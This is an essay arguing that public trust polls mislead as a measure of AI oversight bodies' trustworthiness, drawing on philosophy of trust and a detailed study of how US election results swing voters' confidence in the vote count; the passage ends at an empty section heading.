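# Why public trust can mislead as a measure of AI oversight institutions

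## Trust, trustworthiness and what AI oversight institutions do

Public trust in an institution is an attitude among the people who depend on it. Whether the institution deserves that trust depends on how well it does its work. People may trust a fraudulent investment firm until it collapses, or distrust a safe vaccine programme and refuse the injections for their children. Governments and researchers nonetheless often treat survey figures on trust as a sign of how well an institution works. This is clearly a mistake in US elections, where confidence in the vote count changes with which side won. Whether trust reflects performance is now also a question for the regulators, state institutes and private evaluators that check AI companies and their systems. Their work is technical and partly confidential, so most people cannot judge it directly, and polls are the easiest evidence to consult.

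### Trusting someone to do something

Trust is a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X, as the political scientist Russell Hardin puts it in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude and trustworthiness a property, so trust belongs to A and trustworthiness to B. Trustworthiness also depends on the task. B is trustworthy with respect to X if B is competent, honest and reliable at X, whether or not anyone believes it. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that someone asked "do you trust fishmongers?" should answer "to do what?" She might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, for example, but not to drive the school minibus.

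People often say they trust someone without saying what they trust them to do. Philosophers call this two-place trust (A trusts B), and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, most of them think it derives from three-place trust (A trusts B to do X). Paul Faulkner disagrees, arguing that an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind. The majority view suits institutions better, because institutions exist to perform tasks. If someone trusts a regulator with no particular task in mind, it is hard to say what record of failure would show that the trust was a mistake.

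### Well-placed trust

O'Neill thinks that raising trust is the wrong goal, and that people should instead aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the rest. She makes the argument most fully in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture. The other party gives or withholds trust, so nobody can obtain it directly. Trust benefits the giver only when the recipient deserves it; otherwise it mainly benefits people who deceive others. Her example is Bernard Madoff, to whom supposedly shrewd professionals entrusted billions. Withholding trust can also be a mistake. Some parents in Britain and Germany mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles. More trust would have helped those parents but done further harm to Madoff's clients.

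A poll of public trust does not show who is trustworthy. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI survey in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, against 18% for journalists. These are attitudes to whole professions, but a patient has to decide about one doctor. Other people's attitudes are not evidence about that doctor, just as 50,000 purchases do not prove that a biscuit is good. Direct evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to get. O'Neill argues that this is because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, since a swindle that anyone can detect will fail.

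Her claim about declining trust is weaker than the rest of her case. In the lecture she says that polls generally show falling trust over the decades in which Britain built up its audits, targets and inspections, and she takes this as a sign that something in those systems went wrong. In the talk she finds little evidence of decline in the polls, which show that the public mistrusted journalists and politicians twenty years earlier and still does. Her main argument does not depend on whether trust fell.

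Busuioc and Maggetti (2026), as summarised in *Conditional Values* (2026), take the same position on AI governance. They argue for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches trustworthiness, and against maximising trust without qualification.

### What people judge when they trust

O'Neill thinks people should look for competence, honesty and reliability, while Hardin explains trust in terms of interests. In a passage from his book collected by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, A trusts B because A thinks B values their relationship, wants it to continue, and so has reasons of B's own to take A's interests seriously. B's interests then "encapsulate" A's, in Hardin's word. This account suits public life because people can trust officials without believing they are kind.

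Hardin's account also has counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants them near him for his sexual daydreams. He does want to keep the relationship going, and he behaves reliably, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. A more practical difficulty is that few citizens know enough about an official to work out the official's interests. If trust requires this, most people cannot trust a government at all. *Finding Trust in Government*, a reply to Hardin, argues instead that people can trust a government without being able to work out its representatives' interests. This seems right as a description of what people do, but it leaves open what their trust is based on.

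The best-known answer comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the one who trusts, whether or not the latter can monitor or control them. Three beliefs about the other party feed it. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable. The model adds a fourth input, the propensity to trust, a stable trait that differs from one person to the next. In symbols:

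trust = f(perceived ability, perceived benevolence, perceived integrity, propensity to trust)

All four inputs are facts about A. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the perceived level of integrity matters, not the reasons behind the perception. B's actual conduct affects A's trust only as far as A finds out about it. This is appropriate for a theory of why people trust, but it means that trust in an agency might rise because either the agency or its publicity has improved, and the trust figure alone can't distinguish the two.

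In a workplace, perceptions tend to move closer to the facts as colleagues see how things turn out. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public cannot correct its views of AI this way. Most people lack the expertise to assess a system and often do not notice that they are dealing with one. They cannot easily say what risk they are accepting, and they have no real option of refusing, since they are more subjects of AI than users of it. Knowles and Richards conclude that public trust has to rest on the system of rules, audits and penalties around AI.

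Most people cannot inspect AI oversight institutions, just as they cannot inspect AI systems. In their 1995 model, Mayer and colleagues propose that propensity, a person's general willingness to trust, governs how far that person trusts another party before having any information about it. If most respondents to a survey have never heard of a given testing institute, then on this model their answers will largely reflect how trusting they are in general.

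### Four combinations

Trust and trustworthiness can each be high or low, which gives four cases. The political scientist Pippa Norris builds a typology on these cases in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), comparing people's trust in governments with indicators of those governments' competence, integrity and impartiality. She calls it credulous trust when people overestimate a government's performance and cynical mistrust when they underestimate it. In the table, the examples of investors and bank customers come from O'Neill, the Nordic case from Norris's working paper *Trust in Government Redux* (2022), and the vaccination case from Levi's *Trustworthy Government* (2022).

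| | High trustworthiness | Low trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Nordic citizens trust governments that have little corruption and a professional civil service | Investors hand their savings to Madoff (credulous trust) |
| **Low trust** | Some Americans disbelieve a federal government that was, in Levi's judgement, objectively trustworthy on COVID-19 vaccination (cynical mistrust) | Savers avoid a bank that makes too many mistakes and cannot answer sensible questions |

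A trust survey can show which row of this table an institution belongs in, but choosing the column requires evidence about the institution's work. Norris, drawing on surveys in more than 100 societies, concludes that people commonly underestimate the risks of credulous trust. This is a useful corrective because most public discussion treats only falling trust as a problem.

The four cells simplify a lot. Mayer and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a continuum, and the same institution can belong in different cells for different tasks.

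### Legitimacy, and reliance without trust

Legitimacy is the right to rule, or people's belief that a body has that right. Levi, who studies how governments win compliance, holds that legitimacy requires more than effective government. People must also accept the justification for who holds power and for the policies those in power promote. She gives the example of Canada during the world wars, where many Francophones questioned the government's insistence that they serve. They believed the constitutional bargain allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded, so running the army better would not have answered their objection. Similarly, someone might trust a private evaluator to measure an AI model's hacking ability and still deny that a private body should decide whether the company may release the model.

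People also rely on many things they do not trust. The owner of a shelf that gives way under a vase is disappointed but not betrayed, and the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the possibility of betrayal. Katherine Hawley ties the difference to commitments. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague, but has no reason to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers unless the colleague had agreed to share. By Hawley's test, public bodies are the kind of thing people can trust rather than merely rely on, because they have undertaken to perform certain duties.

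Cooperation can also look like trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a coworker they distrust, because a powerful manager would punish any harm the coworker did. Levi similarly argues that people dealing with government should want to depend on institutional arrangements that make officials act in the public's interest, rather than on trust.

Levi also prefers to judge what people think of a government by whether they comply, protest or refuse, rather than by their survey answers. This avoids some weaknesses of polls, but as the employee's case shows, people also comply out of fear or because they have no alternative. She accepts that the meaning of compliance depends on context, and cites British research in which people who were less able to afford to follow COVID rules were less likely to follow them, whatever they thought of the government. By the same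 reasoning, when a company hands its model to a regulator to avoid a fine, that doesn't show whether it trusts the regulator.

### The bodies that check AI

An AI oversight institution is a body that checks AI developers or their systems. Some are regulators with legal powers. For example, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which provides for information requests and fines. People might trust a regulator to apply its rules evenly and to penalise a large company when the law requires it.

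State testing institutes examine models on behalf of a government. The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies what advanced models can do and tests ways of reducing the risks. In one comparison of cyber abilities, its researchers found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The public might trust such an institute to find dangerous abilities before a model's release and report them honestly to ministers.

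Independent evaluators are not part of government. METR, a nonprofit research group in California, measures what AI models can do on their own, often with access that the developers grant. The relevant tasks for such evaluators are to measure accurately and to publish results that a developer would rather not see.

How much trust the British institute deserves depends on the task. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release. They also note that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not give the institute their new models to test, and that Anthropic had declined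 to submit a model for the second time in a month. So the institute might fully deserve trust to find faults in the models it receives, but much less trust to see every model that ought to be tested. A survey question that asks only whether people trust the institute would not distinguish between the two.

Hardin's account gives another reason to separate the tasks. An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations has a strong interest in keeping its relationship with them. Its relationship with the public is looser, and most people would not notice if it ended. On the encapsulated-interest view, the companies therefore have better grounds for trusting the evaluator than the public does. Its staff may still be entirely honest, but outsiders would need other evidence to know that.

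### Trust as a proxy

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they want to know. Exam results, for example, are a proxy for how much pupils have learned. O'Neill's lecture includes the standard complaint that politicians cite rising scores as proof of rising standards, while employers find that the exams look easier and that their recruits know less than they expected. A good proxy changes when, and only when, its target changes, so exam scores are a poor proxy if they rise because the papers got easier.

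The two requirements are easy to state for trust. Let T be the share of people who say they trust an institution, Q the quality of its work, and Z everything else that sways the answer, such as which party is in power. As a rough approximation,

T = aQ + bZ

For T to be a good proxy for Q, a must be large and b close to zero.

There is some evidence that a is above zero. In her working paper, Norris compared surveys of trust in government in about 80 societies, taken from 2017 to 2021, with expert ratings of how well each country is governed. In open societies, where the press is free, trust was higher where the experts saw less corruption, more effective administration and a stronger rule of law. In closed societies she found no such link. O'Neill's claim that polls give no useful evidence about trustworthiness is therefore too strong, at least for whole governments in countries with a free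 press. Norris attributes the missing link in closed societies to people there lacking the information to judge. An AI testing body in a free country may be nearer to the closed case, since outsiders see so little of what it does.

Her comparison provides much less evidence about b. Trust can be higher on average in well-governed countries and still swing widely within each of them for reasons unrelated to government quality. Seeing those swings requires a case where Z changes sharply while Q stays the same. Elections come close, because the winner can change overnight while the people and machines that count the votes stay largely the same.

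## How election results move confidence in the vote count

American states run elections mostly through county and city officials, and their procedures rarely change between October and December of an election year. If voters' confidence in the count depended on the quality of the counting, it should hardly change over those weeks, and it should not rise among one party's supporters while falling among the other's. Pollsters have asked voters about their confidence before and after most national elections since 2000, a period in which each party has won and lost the presidency several times.

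Confidence does tend to rise once an election is over, whoever wins. Beforehand people are forecasting a count, and afterwards they are judging one that has happened, usually after voting in it themselves. In a 2020 survey by the MIT Election Data and Science Lab, 38% of respondents were very confident before the election that their own vote would count as they intended, and 61% were afterwards. Winners and losers both go through this, so researchers can remove it by subtracting one group's change from the other's:

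effect of the result = (W after − W before) − (L after − L before)

The effect of an election result on confidence is a difference-in-differences, (W after − W before) − (L after − L before), where W is the share of the winner's voters who are confident in the vote count and L is the same share among the loser's voters. The winner-loser gap is W after − L after, the difference in confidence between the two groups once they know the result. If the eventual winner's voters start out much less confident than the loser's, a large effect can leave a small gap, as happened in 2024.

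### The surveys from 2000 to 2012

Sances and Stewart (2014), in *Partisanship and Voter Confidence, 2000–2012*, combined about 30 national surveys. Some pollsters had asked people whether their own vote was counted accurately, others had asked about votes across the country, and some had asked about both. Sances and Stewart counted respondents as confident only if they gave the most confident answer available, usually "very confident".

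They first compared polls from the year before and the year after the elections of 2004, 2006, 2008 and 2012. Confidence in the count of their own vote rose by about 20 percentage points among people who voted for the winning side and fell by about 2 among those who voted for the losing side. The estimated effect of the result was therefore 22 points, with a standard error of 8. For confidence in the national count, it was 32 points, with a standard error of 9. Both effects are clearly above zero, but their sizes are quite uncertain.

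Sances and Stewart tested whether winners' voters were more confident than losers' voters only because people who trust government in general happened to vote for winners. When they added trust in government to their statistical models, the estimates hardly changed. In a survey after the 2000 election, for example, the gap was 38 points without this control and 39 with it.

Panel surveys, which interview the same people twice, are a stricter test of the effect of winning. In 2008, winning had an effect of 47 points on confidence in the country's vote count and 15 points on confidence that the respondent's own vote was counted. In 2012 the figures were 15 and 11. In the 2004 panel, the effect on own-vote confidence was −5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both sides became more confident that year. Sances and Stewart suggest that the winners' confidence had little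 room to rise, since about 85% of Republicans were very confident before the election. The effect of winning therefore varies a great deal between elections.

They also compared states that Barack Obama narrowly won in 2012 with states he narrowly lost, and measured how far Democrats' and Republicans' confidence moved apart at the 50% mark. The effect was 28 points for confidence in the respondent's own state's count. There was no effect for the national count, as expected, because voters in both groups of states had the same president. Differences in the quality of counting probably don't explain the state result, since there is little reason to think that officials counted much better in the states Obama narrowly won, or that only Democrats would have noticed.

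The 2012 figures call for some caution. The paper's appendix lists several surveys under the country's vote but gives their question as one about "your county or city." Similar comparisons of states in 2004 and 2008 showed smaller effects, of 10 points or less.

### The parties change places

Charles Stewart has continued the series with a survey that MIT has run after every presidential election since 2008. *How We Voted in 2024* (Stewart, 2025) reports the 2024 round, which covered 10,200 registered voters, 200 from each state and 200 from Washington, DC. The table gives the share who were very or somewhat confident in the nationwide count.

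| Election | Winner | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Trump (Republican) | 80% | 69% |
| 2020 | Biden (Democrat) | 22% | 93% |
| 2024 | Trump (Republican) | 88% | 79% |

Each time, the winner's party is more confident. Data from the MIT Election Data and Science Lab show the same pattern in earlier elections, measured by the share of people who were very confident about their own vote. Republicans led by 20 points in 2000 and 2004, when George W. Bush won, and Democrats moved ahead when Obama won in 2008. Average confidence among all voters changed little over the six elections from 2000 to 2020 because the parties' movements largely cancelled out. Someone who looked only at the average would have seen a stable institution with stable public support.

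Confidence moves less when people judge a count closer to home. Stewart found that in 2020 the gap in confidence between the parties was 71 points for the national count but 32 points for the respondent's own state. About 63% of Republicans were confident in their own state's count. Since the national count is the sum of the state counts, many Republicans must have thought the problems were in other states. Sances and Stewart suggest that the less people know about a public service, the more they rely on party to judge it. They leave this hypothesis for experiments to test, but the pattern fits it well.

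### Before and after the 2024 election

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 8,072 voters in the weeks after the 2024 election. It reported in *Voters Broadly Positive About How Elections Were Conducted* (2024) that 88% of voters thought officials across the country had run the elections at least somewhat well, up from 59% in 2020. The whole rise came from Trump's voters, whose figure went from 21% to 93%, while the figure for the Democratic candidate's voters fell from 94% to 84%. Confidence in the count of mail ballots rose from 19% to 72% among Trump's voters and fell from 95% to 78% among the Democratic candidate's voters.

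The share of Americans voting by mail fell from 43% in 2020, during the pandemic, to 29% in 2024. Because elections can change this much in four years, the shorter comparison in Pew Research Center's *Voters’ evaluations of the 2024 election process* (2024) is better evidence. In October 2024, 57% of Trump's supporters expected officials to run the election well, and in November 93% of his voters said officials had done so. Among Harris's supporters, the figure fell from 90% to 84%. By the formula above, the effect of the result was 36 − (−6) = 42 points.

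AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, found an even larger effect. For *Voters have more confidence in an accurate vote count* (2024), it interviewed 1,072 adults in mid-October, and in early December it asked a new sample of 1,251 the same question. The table shows the share with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the national count. The totals come from AP-NORC's *Most are confident votes were counted accurately in the 2024 presidential election* (2025), and Axios' *Trump's victory erases GOP skepticism of election results, poll finds* (2025) also reports the Republican and Democratic figures.

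| | October 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 24% | 64% |
| Democrats | 71% | 60% |
| Independents | 37% | 34% |
| All adults | 47% | 57% |

Here the effect was 51 points (40 − (−11)), although the winner-loser gap in December was only 4. Someone who saw only the December poll might conclude that Americans had stopped judging elections by who won. The change among independents, who had no party in the race, was within sampling error.

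*Contingent Confidence* (Clinton, 2025) used near-daily surveys from mid-October to mid-December, with about 2,000 interviews a day around Election Day, which helps separate the effect of the result from that of other events. Republican confidence that officials had counted the national vote accurately jumped as soon as the television networks projected Trump's victory. It rose by 31 points, more than doubling, while Democratic confidence fell by 12. Confidence in the count in respondents' own states moved in a similar way, even though each state has its own procedures. By mid-December, Republicans and Democrats were equally confident, and almost 40% of each group still doubted the count.

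Pew Research Center reports that before the election, 30% of Trump's supporters were confident that officials would stop ineligible people from voting. Afterwards, 45% of his voters were confident that officials had done so. Most of his voters were therefore still not confident about this, although nearly all of them thought officials had run the election well. Confidence among Harris's voters barely changed, from 87% to 88%.

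Clinton also surveyed about 1,400 school board members, local policymakers and election officials. After the election, confidence roughly doubled among the Republicans in this group, much as it had among Republican voters, and stayed the same among the Democrats. Republican election officials were almost 30 points more confident than other local Republican politicians in October, and 20 points more in December. Clinton's data cannot establish whether running elections taught these officials to trust the process or whether people who already trust it are more likely to take the job.

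### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress, and the pattern reversed. States United, an organisation that supports state election officials, published its *Survey* that December. The polling firm YouGov had interviewed the same 1,222 Americans for it just before and just after the vote. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%, and the share of all respondents rose from 47% to 54%. Confidence among independents stayed roughly the same. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence grew from 34% to 39%, though chance could explain part of a change this small in a panel of this size.

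Pew's post-election survey shows a much wider partisan gap than in 2024. *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026) reports that 97% of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate thought officials had run the elections well, against 63% of those who voted for a Republican. The parties had been almost level in July, when 58% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans told Pew they were confident the midterms would be fair and accurate, according to *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (Daniller, 2026). The comparison is rough because the July question was different and went to all adults, not just voters.

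The swings are clearest for mail ballots. Among people who voted for Republican candidates, confidence in the mail count was 19% in 2020, 41% in 2022, 72% in 2024 and 44% in 2026. The accuracy of mail counting is very unlikely to have risen and fallen in this way, and if it had, other voters would probably have noticed too.

The 2022 midterms fit the pattern badly. Republicans won the House of Representatives, yet people who voted for Republican House candidates were 43 points less likely than Democratic voters to say that officials had run the elections well. Stewart found that Republican confidence in the national count had risen 20 points from its 2020 low, but only to about 42%. Winning one chamber of Congress evidently raised Republican confidence much less than winning the presidency did in 2024.

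### What happens to the overall figure

A government that uses confidence as a trust metric will usually quote one number for the whole public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the public is 45% Democrats, 45% Republicans and 10% independents. With AP-NORC's figures for each group, the total is

October: 0.45 × 71 + 0.45 × 24 + 0.10 × 37 ≈ 46%

December: 0.45 × 60 + 0.45 × 64 + 0.10 × 34 ≈ 59%

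In this calculation, confidence rises by 13 points with no change in procedure. Republicans add 18 points to the total and Democrats subtract 5, while independents make almost no difference. AP-NORC's actual total rose by 10 points, from 47% to 57%. The most likely reason for the difference is the weights. With 18% independents and the rest split evenly between the parties, the same calculation gives 46% and 57%.

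In the notation of the previous section, T = aQ + bZ, the quality of the work Q is the same in both months, so the whole change in T comes from bZ. An election office that introduced a new ballot-tracking system in November 2024 could have credited it with the ten-point rise in public confidence a month later, even if the system had contributed nothing. Sances and Stewart warn reformers that any test of whether a reform raises confidence has to account for who won, because otherwise the election result could make a harmful reform look helpful, or a helpful one look harmful.

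### Why the result changes people's answers

One explanation is that people are drawing a reasonable inference. Take a voter who thinks there is an even chance that officials will rig the count against her party. She believes her party would win one time in ten if they did, and one time in two if they counted honestly. If her party wins, Bayes' rule gives

P(rigged | win) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

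If her party loses, the same calculation gives 64%. The numbers are invented, but a winner-loser gap can appear this way without any bias in the reasoning. The result also changes suspicion more for someone who was sure her party was more popular. If she thought it would win an honest count nine times in ten, a victory lowers her suspicion to 10% and a defeat raises it to 90%.

There is a little evidence that a victory reassures voters more if they expected to win an honest count. Republicans who had seen several Trump signs where they lived probably expected to win, and Clinton found that they gained about 9 points more confidence than other Republicans. However, Republicans who said they often voted for winning candidates showed no such difference, and those who saw several signs may just live in more partisan places.

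Surprise at a result also can't easily explain the answers people give months before an election. People seem more confident in the count when their own party holds the White House, even though presidents do not count the votes. In Daniller's figures, 75% of Republicans expected a fair and accurate election in April 2020 under Trump, 46% and 47% did in the summers of 2022 and 2024 under Biden, and 55% did in July 2026 under Trump again. The figures for Democrats at the same four times were 46%, 81%, 77% and 58%.

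Psychologists offer a different explanation, motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want to be true. People dislike learning that most voters rejected their side, and doubting the count is a way to avoid the thought. If this is right, confidence should change most among people most attached to their party. Clinton tested this by re-interviewing 6,000 voters and measuring how much more warmly each felt towards one party than the other. Confidence did change more among the most polarised voters, but not by a lot. One standard deviation more polarisation went with a rise in confidence about 6 points larger among Republicans and a fall about 5 points larger among Democrats.

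That is small compared with the overall change. Of the 1,200 Republicans in the panel, 37.5% were confident after the election but not before. The finding also doesn't rule out honest inference, because people who loathe the other party are more likely to suspect it of cheating beforehand, so a win gives them more reason to revise that suspicion.

The remaining possible explanation is elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other prominent figures about what their supporters should think of an institution. The 2016 election helps separate the effect of cues from the effect of winning, because Trump spent the campaign calling the system "rigged" and then won. If his supporters had simply followed his cues, they should have kept doubting the count. Sinclair, Smith and Tucker (2018), in *It's Largely a Rigged System*, found that winning weakened the effect of these cues, and that the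 result changed confidence by similar amounts among winners and losers.

Something similar happened in 2024. Trump was casting doubt on the election even on polling day, in the hours before his victory was clear. Republican confidence still doubled after the result, which outweighed cues that had lasted for months and in some respects for years.

Candidates' cues appear to matter more to the losing side. Trump refused to accept his loss in 2020, and 21% of his voters thought officials had run that election well. Harris conceded the day after the 2024 election, and 84% of her voters thought officials had run it well. Morning Consult's *Trust in elections increased in 2024, especially among Republicans* reports that trust in US elections generally fell by 32 points among Republicans in 2020 and by 18 among Democrats in 2024.

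Both parties had lost the presidency, so losing alone does not explain the difference. The pandemic and the surge in mail voting may explain some of it. But Republicans had been quite confident in the spring of 2020, and the MIT Election Data and Science Lab notes that Republicans who believed there was fraud named Trump as their main source. The lab attributes that year's record 32-point gap in own-vote confidence largely to his attempts to discredit the result.

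Cues would also help explain 2022. According to the Associated Press' *Republicans’ trust in U.S. elections jumps after Trump’s win, AP-NORC poll finds* (2025), Trump kept questioning elections throughout Biden's presidency, and many Republicans still believed that Biden had not won legitimately. A House majority was probably too weak a signal to outweigh that. Most plausibly, the result moves confidence quickly, while leaders influence how far the losers' confidence falls and how long their doubts last.

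### What before-and-after surveys cannot show

These surveys cannot cleanly separate the effect of the result from the effect of what politicians say about it. Clinton says the changes around the 2024 election reflect both. Trump and his allies said much less about fraud once he won, so Republicans learned the result and heard the new message almost at once. The speed of the change is some evidence that the result itself mattered, since opinion usually follows politicians' messages more gradually. But no survey could show how Republicans would have responded if Trump had won and kept insisting that officials had rigged the count.

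Polls that question new people each time can also mislead because people may change which party they identify with. Someone who called herself an independent in October might call herself a Republican after a Republican victory, and the party figures would then change without anyone changing their view of the count. Panels avoid this by questioning the same people repeatedly. Clinton's panel agrees closely with the daily surveys, so party switching is unlikely to explain much of the movement in 2024. Neither method shows whether respondents believe what they say, since some may answer out of loyalty to their side.

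The surveys show only partly how long the effect lasts. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* found that the changes after the 2024 election persisted into the first months of 2025, and Stewart found Democratic confidence almost as high in 2022 as after Biden's victory. The change therefore outlasts the first few days of celebration or disappointment. However, Democrats' confidence in the 2024 count, at 79%, was still much closer to that of the winners in 2020 than to that of the losers.

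These surveys also can't show whether good administration affects confidence, because they compare moments when the quality of the counting was nearly the same. They are good for estimating b but useless for estimating a. If officials had lost many ballots between the two interviews, confidence might have fallen sharply in both parties. Estimating a requires comparing elections that differ in quality, with audits or other records to show which ones officials ran well.

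## How much the quality of elections affects confidence

Since the 2000 presidential election, when many people in Florida lost their votes because of confusing ballots and faulty punch cards, researchers have developed several measures of election quality that do not depend on public opinion. They can use these to see whether voters are more confident in places that run elections well.

### Measuring quality without opinion polls

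The simplest measure is the residual vote rate, the share of voters who turned out but whose vote for president is missing from the count:

residual vote rate = (turnout − votes counted for president) / turnout

A ballot may have no valid vote recorded for a race because a machine misread it, the voter marked two candidates by mistake, or the voter left the race blank on purpose. According to the MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *2024 EPI Methodology Report* (2026), between 0.5% and 0.75% of voters abstain deliberately, so even perfect equipment would not bring the rate of missing votes to zero. The national average rate was 1.42% in 2016, 0.89% in 2020 and 1.06% in 2024. It was lowest in 2020, when Republican confidence fell sharply and Democratic confidence peaked, so the rate cannot explain both parties' confidence levels.

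The Elections Performance Index (EPI), which the Pew Charitable Trusts launched in 2013 and the MIT lab now runs, combines the residual vote rate with 18 other indicators, including waiting times, the share of mail ballots that officials reject, and whether state law requires an audit. On most indicators, a state receives a score between 0 and 1 according to where it falls between the worst and best results on record, and the overall score is an average. A few indicators come from surveys that ask people about their experiences, such as how long they queued, rather than their opinions of the system.

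The MIT Election Data and Science Lab acknowledges that the index covers convenience far better than integrity. Its indicators for counting mostly record whether a state has put a good practice into law, not how well officials carry it out. The index is therefore a better guide to how easily people can vote than to how accurately officials count votes, which is the subject of the confidence questions. It does show that quality was steady in recent years, since the lab's *U.S. Election Administration Remained Strong in 2024* reports that no indicator changed dramatically in any state between 2020 and 2024. Over the same four years, Republican confidence in the national count quadrupled.

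Audits check the count. Officials take a sample of paper ballots, count them by hand and compare the totals with the machine count. In a risk-limiting audit, they keep enlarging the sample until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance they will accept of letting a wrong result stand. Georgia set it at 5% in 2024. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024), 381 of the 442 batches that counties recounted matched the original totals exactly.

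Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) collected audits of the 2020 election from across the country and found that the audits had shifted the net presidential vote by only about 0.007%. This is the best evidence that the 2020 count was accurate, although the audits vary in quality. The advocacy group Free Speech For People argues that the audits in most swing states are too weak to confirm who won, but says this is not a sign of manipulation.

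### Georgia's hand count

Georgia chose the 2020 presidential race for its risk-limiting audit. Joe Biden had won the state by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. According to the Carter Center, which observed the audit, the margin was so narrow that retrieving a large enough sample would have been more work than counting every ballot. Workers in all 159 counties therefore counted all the ballots by hand between 11 and 19 November.

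VotingWorks, the nonprofit that supplied the software, gave the results in its *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). The hand count differed from the machine count by 0.1053% in total votes (about 5,300 votes) and by 0.0099% in the margin (about 500 votes). Both differences were much smaller than Biden's lead. He also won in a second machine count.

In *Winners, Losers, and Voter Confidence in Response to Partisan Electoral Reform*, Hood and McKee tracked Georgians' opinions over this period. Before the election, 62% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats expected it to be fair and accurate, a difference within sampling error. The table shows how many were confident afterwards that votes across the state had been counted as voters intended.

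| | After the 2020 election | Spring 2021 | After the 2022 midterms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 94% | 97% | 85% |
| Independents | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Republicans | 26% | 28% | 70% |

The spring 2021 survey began on 31 March. The next day, the Carter Center (2021) published its final report on Georgia's hand count. The Center called the count the largest of any race in US history and a reason for more confidence in the state's elections. In the survey, 71% of Republicans said that Biden had won Georgia through fraud.

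Republican confidence recovered after the 2022 midterms, when the party won every statewide contest except the Senate race. That year's audit was less demanding, because it covered a race decided by 9 points. Georgia's elections may also have improved, since the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the state rose from 21st to 11th on the EPI. But better administration should have reassured both parties, whereas Democratic confidence fell by 12 points.

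Republican confidence might have been even lower without the hand count, and there is no otherwise identical state that skipped the count to compare Georgia with. But the case does show that a thorough check can leave most of the losing side unconvinced.

Stark (2024), the Berkeley statistician who invented risk-limiting audits, argues that Georgia's original count, recount and audit disagree with one another and were all unreliable. He thinks an audit cannot make a badly run election trustworthy. If officials have lost ballots, for example, even a perfect hand count of the rest will miss them. VotingWorks itself says that the audit confirms only who won, not the exact margin. Stark's criticism doesn't imply that Trump won, and it can't explain what Republicans thought in 2020, because he published it almost four years later.

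### What people look for in an audit

The hand count may have persuaded so few Republicans partly because people pay little attention to what an audit finds. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on 2,000 Americans. In the first, some respondents heard only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Others also heard that an audit had left the outcome unchanged, and some of these heard that the audit had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the total vote.

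Hearing about the audit alone had no detectable effect. Adding a figure slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, by almost the same amount whether the figure was 0.02% or 1%. No version significantly changed people's confidence that votes had been counted as intended.

Jaffe and colleagues think it is rational not to lose confidence in an election over a few errors that don't change the winner. This seems right for small errors, but 1% is fifty times as large as 0.02% and more than three times Biden's margin in Georgia. People who respond the same way to both figures are not using them to judge how well officials counted.

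In the second experiment, respondents chose which of two counties had the more reliable result. The counties' audits differed at random in features such as their size, who ran them and how many errors they found. Posting the audit results publicly raised confidence the most, and withholding them lowered it the most. People also preferred audits of 10% of ballots to audits of 1%, and outside contractors to state or local officials. Whether the audit found 0, 10 or 100 errors had no consistent effect.

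Some of these preferences are sensible, because a larger sample gives better evidence and outsiders can check results that officials publish. The preference for contractors is less clearly about quality. It came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues trace this difference to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders to re-examine the 2020 result and the reviews became partisan fights.

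Because the researchers assigned these details at random, the experiments can show cause and effect, which most of the evidence on election quality cannot. However, the elections were imaginary, and no politician was telling respondents that the vote had been stolen. The researchers also kept most of the errors realistically small, and they accept that very large ones could damage confidence.

### Better-run counties and states

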